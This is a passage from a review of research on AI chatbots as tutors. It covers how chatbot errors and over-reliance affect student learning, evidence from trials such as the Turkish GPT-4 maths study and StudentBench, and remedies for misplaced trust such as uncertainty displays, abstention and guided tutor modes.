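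An explanation can also contain an unnoticed error when its final answer is correct. One question asked students to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and whether it had any children (1 for yes, 0 for no). In 30 cases, the feedback treated this variable as the number of children. In the example Herklotz and colleagues give, the written formula subtracts 66.72 euros twice, for two children, but the stated answer of 945.36 euros is the correct result of subtracting it once. A student who compared only the final answers would miss the error, and might then subtract about 200 euros instead of 67 for a family with three children.

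Whether an error is silent depends partly on the student. Someone unsure about regression might take the complaint about 30 cents seriously, while someone who had mastered types of variable would catch the false claim about medians. The errors also fell mostly on students who were already struggling. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was flawed, compared with under 3% on right ones. Herklotz and colleagues didn't test what students learned, so they are assuming, plausibly, that silent errors do lasting harm.

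### When a chatbot judges a student's work

Students also ask chatbots whether their own work is right. In the field study *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed 900 conversations between intended users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had configured. Three of the failures they looked for concern how a chatbot judges the student.

| Failure | What the chatbot does | Example |
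|---|---|---|
| Missed error | Overlooks or approves a student's mistake | Praises a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 |
| False error | Marks a correct answer as wrong | Rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer |
| Misjudged level | Pitches an explanation too high or too low | Uses limits to explain division to a student who has never seen a fraction |

Each of these occurred in no more than 10% of conversations, but that figure may understate the risk to a student who asks for feedback. A chatbot can miss an error only if the student makes one, and four of the ten busiest chatbots answered questions about syllabuses and deadlines. In a law course at the University of Wollongong, where students submitted answers for feedback, 40 to 54% of conversations about complex scenarios contained faulty feedback, compared with 6 to 27% of those about simpler questions.

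Marking a wrong answer as right probably harms learning more than marking a right answer as wrong. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of an automatic grader's mistakes. According to Orgill's (2026) summary, marking wrong answers as right harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect the grader in these cases. A student whose correct answer is rejected has a reason to go over it again and may come to understand it better, while a student praised for a wrong answer will usually move on.

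A chatbot that reports an error where there is none can do harm if the student then gives up a sound method. A chatbot can also mislead students about the task itself. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that repeatedly failed to fix faulty code and eventually told the student that the code had no faults, so the exercise had no solution. A beginner who believed this would stop looking for the bug.

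### Learning from a tutor that is often wrong

Some students learn a good deal from unreliable chatbots. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 physics students, 141 of whom gave usable results. The students took a test on Newtonian mechanics and then spent up to 40 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One group discussed the questions they had got wrong, while the other discussed the history of physics. The researchers warned students that the AI was a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong.

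| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% |

Experts also marked the AI's side of the conversations. The researchers compared these marks with students' results on matching questions and found initial evidence that improvement didn't depend on whether the AI had been correct.

These students were in a very different position from the people in the statistics experiment, so the two results may not conflict. The students already knew their original answers were wrong and had to explain their reasoning before the AI replied, so even a bad reply could prompt them to rethink the problem. In the statistics lesson, people could turn to the chatbot for facts they didn't have. We can't tell how much the warning helped in the students' trial, because it had no group that discussed its mistakes without one.

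Whether a chatbot helps may also depend on how its accuracy compares with the student's. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, gave master's students GPT-4o's answers and explanations, some of them wrong, for multiple-choice exercises. Some students took the test first without this help and then with it.

| Course | GPT-4o's score | Students without help | Same students with help | Number of students |
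|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 90% | 80.9% | 85.5% | 11 |
| Computer vision | 84% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 9 |

In the data course, where GPT-4o did better than most students, seven of the 11 students improved. In the vision course, where it did worse, none of the nine improved and two got lower scores. The study had only 36 students in one course and 34 in the other across all groups, and its main statistical test found no significant effects. The students could also see the explanations while answering, so their scores show how the output influenced their answers, not what they learned from it.

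People sometimes take an earlier experiment as evidence that errors in AI help do little harm. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 adults algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups wasn't significant. ChatGPT's help failed quality checks on 32% of problems. Having the model solve each problem several times and keeping the most common answer cut the failure rate to nearly 0% in algebra and 13% in statistics.

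The gains in that experiment are averages over many hints, so they don't measure the effect of a single wrong one. Jill Barshay of *The Hechinger Report*, an education news outlet, points out that the participants were paid adults recruited online, and that 120 of roughly 400 didn't finish. Struggling students might give up sooner.

### Why a first explanation persists

A student who learns that an explanation was wrong may keep using it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire.

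One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction that gives no other cause leaves that model incomplete. Without the paint and gas, nothing explains the fire, so people keep using the account they have. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the paint and gas less when they learned of another cause. Another explanation is that the correction doesn't erase the original claim from memory, so people may recall the claim without the correction.

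Suppose a chatbot tells a student that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. If a teacher says only that this is false, the student has no explanation for summer. The teacher also has to explain that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight and longer days for part of the year. Even then, the student may still believe other things they inferred from the old explanation, such as that Australia and Britain have summer at the same time.

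*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) shows how incomplete a correction can be. Participants talked with an AI designed to correct a misconception about psychology that they held strongly. Immediately afterwards, their belief in it averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 among people who had discussed something neutral. The effect was large, but it still left people, on average, roughly undecided about a false claim. However, they had probably believed the claim for years, and an error learned recently from a chatbot may be easier to correct.

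### When noticing an error helps

Finding a mistake can also help people learn. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment in which 400 adults practised setting up equations, starts from the premise that people learn substantially from trying, failing and seeing even a simple correction. In *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (2001), Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to correct a mistake after feedback if they had been sure of their answer, perhaps because the surprise made them pay attention. Butler, Fazio and Marsh later found that some of these confident errors returned after a week.

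But these learners made the mistakes themselves and promptly received the right answer. Someone else's mistake seems to help mainly people who know enough to understand it. *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007) found that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped learners with good prior knowledge apply what they had learned to new kinds of problem. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with only correct solutions, although highlighting the errors in the incorrect ones helped them.

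A chatbot rarely points out its own errors, and challenging it may not settle whether an answer is right. If a student objects and the chatbot apologises, it may be correcting a mistake or just agreeing with the student. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* points out that students can't tell which. A student who rejects a wrong answer also still has to find the right one. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), people adopted fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in every reply, but the effects on learning were mixed.

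### The trial that would settle the matter

We most need a trial in which a weak and a strong model teach the same lesson and students are tested some weeks later. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It invited students from all majors and randomly assigned them to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or unrelated videos. The tutors taught material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Students didn't know which AI they had, and they took tests without help before and after the lesson. The analysis covered 2,383 people.

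As a group, the AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and their results were statistically equivalent to those of human tutors. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model that cost about 7 cents a session, also met the equivalence test. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced gains similar to those of GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Cheaper tutors didn't necessarily teach less, which is good news for people who use free models.

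But "equivalent" allowed for a difference of up to about 4 points, and students took the final test in the same session. The loss of 1.75 points in the earlier example falls well within that margin. A weak model could therefore teach well overall and still leave students with a few false beliefs. Students disputed about 11% of the answers to the quantitative practice problems they had tried with GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor, though some of the disputed answers may have been right.

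A trial that compared only total scores would have to be very large. Suppose, with invented error rates, that Luna misleads students on 7% of topics and Sol on 4%, and that each error lowers a student's score on that topic by 35 points. Average scores would differ by only about 1 point. If scores varied as much as the gains in *StudentBench*, researchers would need about 4,000 students per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

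It would be more efficient to record every explanation, have teachers mark it, and test each student on the particular claims they had read. The topics Luna gets wrong are probably harder, so the researchers should also plant errors at random in some lessons. They could test students at the end of the lesson and again two weeks later, with questions that ask them to apply the idea in a new setting. Between the two tests, some students should get only a correction and others a full replacement explanation.

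Occasional mistakes would be a small drawback of having a tutor if students had mostly forgotten the errors after two weeks or had corrected them through ordinary study. But if the errors persisted and spread to new problems, even a small difference between Luna and Sol could matter over several years of school.

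## Whether relying on correct answers weakens learning

A chatbot can weaken a student's learning even when its answers are correct. If it solves a problem the student could have solved alone, the student misses the practice. But it may also clear up a misunderstanding that would have kept the student stuck. Researchers have run dozens of trials, and the results conflict.

### What effort does, and what an explanation does

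Trying to remember something makes it easier to remember later. *Evidence-Based Learning Strategies in Medicine Using AI* describes experiments by Kornell and colleagues in which people who tested themselves gave more correct answers than people who only read the material. The advantage was clear when the final test came more than 24 hours later and the self-testers had spent at least as much time as the readers. Butler found that repeated testing also helped people apply what they had learned to new questions.

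Suppose a student learned last week that ice floats because water expands as it freezes, and now has to explain why ice floats. Without help, the student has to think of density and then of expansion, as an exam will require. If a chatbot gives the explanation straight away, the student only has to recognise it, which is much easier and can feel like knowing it.

Effort doesn't help everyone, though. A student who thinks ice floats because it is cold can't recall a cause they never learned, and may just repeat the mistake. *Turning Errors into Successes* describes good practice as a loop in which a student tries a problem, makes a mistake, gets feedback and tries again until they succeed. A problem with too many unfamiliar parts can overwhelm a beginner before the loop starts.

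Enthusiasts and critics of chatbots could both accept this account. They disagree about how often students get the answer before making any effort, and how much less they learn when that happens.

### GPT-4 in Turkish maths classes

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The study involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems before taking an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

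Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
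| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores in the two GPT rows are the first group's averages plus the estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% in relative terms, or 5.4 points out of 100. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

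GPT Base was often wrong, so the study doesn't quite test whether relying on correct answers weakens learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the team asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly because the chatbot misled them, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice.

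The team favours the second explanation, that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". If errors were the main cause, exam scores should have fallen most on topics where GPT Base usually got the practice problem wrong. Its errors sharply lowered practice scores but had little effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The most common message students sent was a request for the answer.

By the same analysis, a chatbot that never erred would still have lowered exam scores by an estimated 3.5 points compared with a textbook, about two-thirds of the observed loss. But the plausible range runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2, so the trial can't establish that correct answers did harm. Comparing GPT Tutor with GPT Base doesn't settle the question either, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students.

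Current models make far fewer mistakes on school maths than those of 2023. A student who copies from one will be misled less often, but will also find copying more rewarding. If Bastani and colleagues are right that students use chatbots as a crutch, the harm to learning could have grown since then.

### Summaries instead of links

A chatbot also removes much of the effort of finding and combining information. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared people who learned about a topic from an AI summary with people who used ordinary web links. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, those who used AI tended to develop shallower knowledge, even when the core facts in the results were the same.

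In one experiment, 1,501 people judged advice that participants had written after their research, without knowing which tool each writer had used. They found advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These judgments are better evidence than participants' own impressions of how much they had learned. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. A student with an exam coming up might ask the chatbot more questions or read the summary more carefully.

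Writing advice is also a different task from passing a test. Someone who has read six web pages has more examples and details to draw on, which makes their advice richer, but they wouldn't necessarily remember the central facts better a month later.

### Four weeks of checking the news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so its verdicts should mostly have been right.

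The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15.3-point drop as a decline from before the study started, which would be more alarming than what the researchers measured. The figure compares judgements made just after using the chatbot, four weeks apart. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and that change could easily be chance. Participants may have been tired or less attentive after relying on the chatbot, then recovered before the next session.

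The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so the fall in accuracy might have happened because people were bored with judging headlines by the third session or because the later items were harder. Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items and hardly changed on real ones. If participants had just become more inclined to call everything real, they would have done better on the real items. They seem to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least for a while.

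The study provides stronger evidence of a lack of learning. After three sessions with a mostly accurate chatbot that explained its reasoning, participants were no better at spotting fakes on their own, yet about a quarter had come to believe that the chatbot had taught them how.

### Tutors that helped

Other trials have found that students learn a great deal from AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course. One week, half the students worked with an AI tutor at home while the rest attended a class built around activities and group work. The groups swapped the following week.

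Students scored 2.75 before the lessons. The median score was 4.5 after the AI lessons and 3.5 after the classes, so the gain was more than twice as large with AI. Half of the students finished the AI lesson in 49 minutes or less, compared with about an hour of teaching in class.

This tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. Kestin and colleagues gave it step-by-step solutions so that it wouldn't have to work them out, and their software led students through each problem one part at a time. The comparison may also make the tutor look slightly better than it was. The results include 174 scores from the classes but only 142 from the AI lessons, and the missing students could have been less motivated. The researchers adjusted for earlier test scores, which should remove some of this bias but probably not all of it. They tested students just after the lessons.

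Two trials in West African schools also found gains. The trial in Sierra Leone, which Google helped run, had 1,423 students. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, secondary students improved their English in after-school sessions with a chatbot. Teachers guided the work in both countries. The comparison group in Nigeria didn't get the after-school sessions, so some of the gain there may have come from the extra time.

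*Turning Errors into Successes* tested which kind of help works. Its 400 adults, none of whom could set up a simple equation about fencing, each tried three practice problems. After every attempt they got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a standard explanation
- the standard explanation plus an AI-written account of their own mistake
- a conversation with an AI that asked questions until they found the equation, or gave it to them after six replies

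One problem concerned a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The AI asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed it. The participant removed a whole side, and the AI asked whether the gate took up the entire side. This led the participant to the right equation, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

People who received this questioning, often called Socratic tutoring, scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practised problems than people who read explanations. The researchers had predicted that the questioning would waste time. People who were questioned did no better on two other questions that went beyond what they had practised. The 9-point difference only just met the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the questioning took 13 minutes, while reading explanations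 took about 7. People in the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

The personalised explanations did no better than the standard ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing only the correct equation. This casts some doubt on the idea that a chatbot helps mainly by tailoring its explanation to the student. Everyone improved considerably on the kind of problem they had failed at the start, which suggests that seeing a correct answer isn't harmful in itself. However, they all had to attempt each problem before they saw its answer.

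Students don't necessarily make good use of a guided tutor when one is available. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites a two-year trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

### Weighing the trials

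The most useful overview is a November 2026 review from Stanford by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. In a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, they found 52 with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in their March edition. Forty-two of the 52 concern tools for students. They conclude that students are more likely to learn from AI if they ask it to explain unfamiliar material than if they have it do the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

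The largest study of students producing work covers 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who had previously got 70% right would fall to about 64%.

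This average includes students who never used a chatbot, so the loss among those who did may be larger. But anything else that made students worse at working with text after 2022 could produce a similar pattern. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same thing might be happening in writing and science.

Results for learning new material are more encouraging. In Contractor and Reyes' *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. The benefits lasted better for students who mainly asked for explanations than for those who had AI draft the essay. But students chose how to use AI, so this difference may be due to more diligent students asking for explanations.

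Most of the papers in the Stanford review are preprints, most of the trials of student tools took place in universities, and a language model did the first round of screening. Few studies follow students for more than a few weeks. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains.

Averages over many trials should carry less weight. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits. A more cautious meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, so the average is little help to someone deciding how to use a particular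 chatbot.

### Why the results differ

In a newer experiment, Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer at once did better on the final test. This is evidence against the conclusion many people draw from the Turkish trial, that chatbots should give hints and not answers. Vague hints may waste effort that students could better spend on a clear explanation, whereas the hints in the Turkish trial's GPT Tutor came from teachers who knew the usual mistakes.

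Direct tests have given little support to the idea that students just need to try a problem before getting help, as everyone did in *Turning Errors into Successes*, although the idea fits the research on memory. Singh and colleagues made some graduate students attempt a debugging task before seeing AI hints, and found no significant difference in what they later knew. In a German experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students who could use a chatbot immediately learned more than those who had to wait ten minutes.

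How much an AI tool appears to help depends greatly on whether students still have it during the test. GPT Base would have looked like a success if Bastani and colleagues had measured only the practice problems. In a semester-long US course, early access to an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on exams taken without it. Teachers who see only homework could easily overestimate what students can do without the chatbot.

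Immediate tests could also make AI look better than it is, because reading a clear explanation may be enough to pass a test ten minutes later, while the benefit of effortful recall shows up mainly after a day or more. Barcaui gave 85 Brazilian business students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT did worse. But in Contractor and Reyes' study, the students who used AI still had an advantage after a week, so a delay doesn't always reverse the result.

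| Study | Comparison group used | Final test | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Textbook and notes | Same session | Worse with plain GPT-4, no different with hints |
| Kestin and colleagues | Active class | Just after the lesson | Better |
| *Turning Errors into Successes* | Written explanations | Just after practice | Slightly better with AI questioning, on practised skills |
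| Barcaui | Traditional study resources | 45 days later | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Traditional resources | Immediately and a week later | Better |

A chatbot may help students learn more than a textbook alone, but less than good study habits would. In a trial in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, Kreijkes and colleagues found that taking notes, with or without a chatbot, led to better understanding and recall than using the chatbot alone. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. Similarly, the Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. Surveys in which students say that AI helps them understand their schoolwork are therefore weak evidence that it does.

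Differences in study time make these comparisons harder to interpret. In Barcaui's study, the ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours preparing, while the others spent 5.8. The ChatGPT users may have learned less because AI replaced their thinking, or just because they studied for 45% less time. A student who spent the saved hours on another subject might have learned just as much overall.

Lehmann and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind among students learning to program. Those with ChatGPT covered more topics but understood them less well, with no overall effect on learning. As a rough rule,

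total learned = topics covered × share of each topic understood.

Suppose one student covers 10 topics and understands 60% of each, while another covers 12 and understands 50%. Both learn the same amount overall, but the second will struggle more if the next course builds on those topics. ChatGPT widened the gap between students who started with little knowledge and those who started with more.

### Calculators and search engines

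People raised similar worries about earlier tools, and students kept learning. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that students who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Calculators seemed to do the most harm when they performed a skill that pupils were still learning.

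*The calculator analogy* argues that the effects of language models, like those of calculators, will depend on how teachers and students use them, but that both the opportunities and the risks are greater. One reason is that a chatbot can do a whole word problem, while a calculator still leaves the student to decide what to add or divide. The students in the ALEKS study presumably had calculators long before 2022, so calculators can't explain why they did worse on word problems afterwards.

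Research on how search engines affect memory is not fully settled. In one experiment in *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), people typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered fewer of them if they believed the computer would save what they typed. In another, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard trivia questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

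Camerer and colleagues (2018) retested the second result with a larger sample, as part of a project that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no such effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find the first result, that people remember saved information less well, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would keep it. So there is fair evidence that people make less effort to remember what they expect to find again, but these experiments fall well short of showing that search engines have damaged memory in general.

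Forgetting a safely stored fact may be sensible, since it frees attention for other things. This argument is weaker for chatbots because they don't store a fixed answer. Someone who remembers which file contains a formula can find it there again, but ChatGPT may give a different explanation the next time they ask. Melumad and Yun also compared AI with web search and found that people learned better with search. Even if search engines have made people lazier about remembering, chatbots seem to weaken learning more.

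A skill can still be valuable when a tool can perform it. An accountant can rely on a calculator partly because they would notice a total that was ten times too large. Bastani and colleagues make the same point about AI at work, where people have to check the output of a tool that sometimes fails. A student who has always had ChatGPT set up the equation may hand in correct answers but be unable to tell when the equation is wrong.

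## What reduces misplaced trust

It is easy to make people trust a chatbot less. A sufficiently alarming warning would lead them to reject every answer, which would end over-reliance but also cost them every correct explanation. A good remedy makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which we can measure as

discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

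Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones scores 20 points, the difference between the two. If a warning lowers those shares to 70% and 50%, the score is still 20. That person ends up with fewer false beliefs, but only because they have become more suspicious of all answers.

### Changing the answer

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question. But in the same project, eight interviewees disagreed about what a confidence rating means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

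In the project's main experiment, 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, such as watering a snake plant every day. Participants rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the marking affected ratings as much as correctness did. It shifted belief in right and wrong answers about equally. Even if the marking had always matched the truth, right answers would have scored only about 0.3 points higher than wrong ones.

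How a chatbot expresses uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three remedies. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The remedies were ending the advice with a reminder to verify it, highlighting its uncertain words in red, and arguing for an answer without naming it. The table covers only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

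| What came with the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed, but it didn't do so when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The major chatbots already carry similar warnings, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may stop noticing a message that never changes.

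Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people, who answered eight medical questions and could search the web. Discernment was about 31 points when the chatbot showed no uncertainty, 31 when it highlighted uncertain words, 30 when it rated each step of its reasoning and 22 when it gave one overall score. These differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the displays improved accuracy. Rating each step also led people to search the web less, on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. They may have felt that the ratings made their own checking unnecessary.

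Abstention requires less of the reader, because a chatbot that declines to answer gives them nothing false to believe. On the provisional figures for obscure facts, a reader who accepts three-quarters of wrong answers would form about 36 false beliefs per 100 questions with GPT-6 Luna and 17 with Claude Haiku 5.5, which declines more often. The reader would get only 5 fewer right answers from Haiku. Companies may still hesitate to train their models to abstain. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research in which human raters often preferred confident-sounding responses whether or not they were correct.

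Source links also reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but a link helps only if it leads to a reliable page. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded chatbot that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Experts who reviewed answers based on web searches objected to the sources in over a third of them, usually because a source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. The answers were fluent and on topic, so readers couldn't have guessed from the text that the sources were poor.

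Showing the relevant passage may work better than a link. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check claims that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the claims were false. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The false version was that breeding success rose 35%. People who saw three relevant paragraphs judged the claims about as accurately as people who had the whole article, and faster. Those who got an AI-written explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. Students who check an answer by asking the chatbot to justify it could also miss errors.

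Another option is to generate several answers and highlight the statements on which they disagree. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which people saw ten answers to the same question. Some participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. This is reasonable if a model's wrong answers vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. But if a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, three answers will all contain it 73% of the time, and their agreement will wrongly reassure the reader. Generating three answers also takes about three times as much computation as generating one. A company might do better to compare the answers itself and show only the most common one, which nearly eliminated errors in ChatGPT's algebra hints when Pardos and Bhandari tried it.

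A less friendly chatbot might also reduce misplaced trust. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm. A neutral tone takes no extra work to produce, though users may enjoy it less.

All of these changes address trust that a chatbot's accuracy doesn't justify. Abstention would also help people who don't pay for a chatbot, if companies applied it to their free models. None of the changes helps a student who copies a correct solution without thinking, and abstention means fewer answers for a student who has no textbook or teacher.

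### Changing the interaction

Asking students for their own answer first could reduce both copying and misplaced trust. They have to attempt the question, and then have something to compare with the chatbot's reply. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites research in which prompting people to think before accepting AI recommendations reduced over-reliance.

Answering before seeing advice is far from a complete solution. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, but those who got plain advice followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. This is partly understandable, because only 36% of first answers were right, so most people had little reason to defend theirs. A student who is new to a topic is in a similar position. The evidence that answering first helps learning is also weak, since the trial by Singh and colleagues found no significant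 benefit from making students attempt a task before they saw hints.

A delay before the answer appears, or before the student can accept it, might encourage more thought. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, recorded how long 36 Estonian high school students took to decide whether to use ChatGPT's solutions to maths puzzles. Slower students accepted fewer wrong solutions (correlation −0.41) but also rejected more right ones (correlation 0.35). They may have been slower because they distrusted ChatGPT, so this doesn't show what a forced delay would do. But it gives little reason to expect that a delay would help students tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the German experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students who had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot learned less.

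Tutor modes go further by withholding the answer. ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, both launched in 2025, ask questions and lead the student through a problem in steps. Students can leave either mode at any time and ask for the solution in an ordinary chat.

The Sierra Leone trial, in which maths scores rose, used Google's version, Guided Learning, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google tutoring model whose teaching abilities the company has since built into Gemini, with 165 students in UK secondary schools. Students did at least as well with LearnLM as with human tutors, and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems. But Google took part in both trials, and neither tested the chatbot without human supervision. Teachers led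 the lessons in Sierra Leone, and 17 human tutors reviewed every message LearnLM drafted in the UK trial.

The more independent evidence comes from similar tutors, and it is mixed. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey avoided the harm that plain GPT-4 caused but didn't raise exam scores, even though it had solutions and teachers' notes that study mode won't have for most worksheets. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports on a summer statistics course in which some students learned to use a chatbot for hints and reasoning. Those students asked for more of this kind of help, and students who used the chatbot this way showed a promising pattern on a later quiz taken without it. But the study was small and not randomised, and the guided students also received extra training and reminders.

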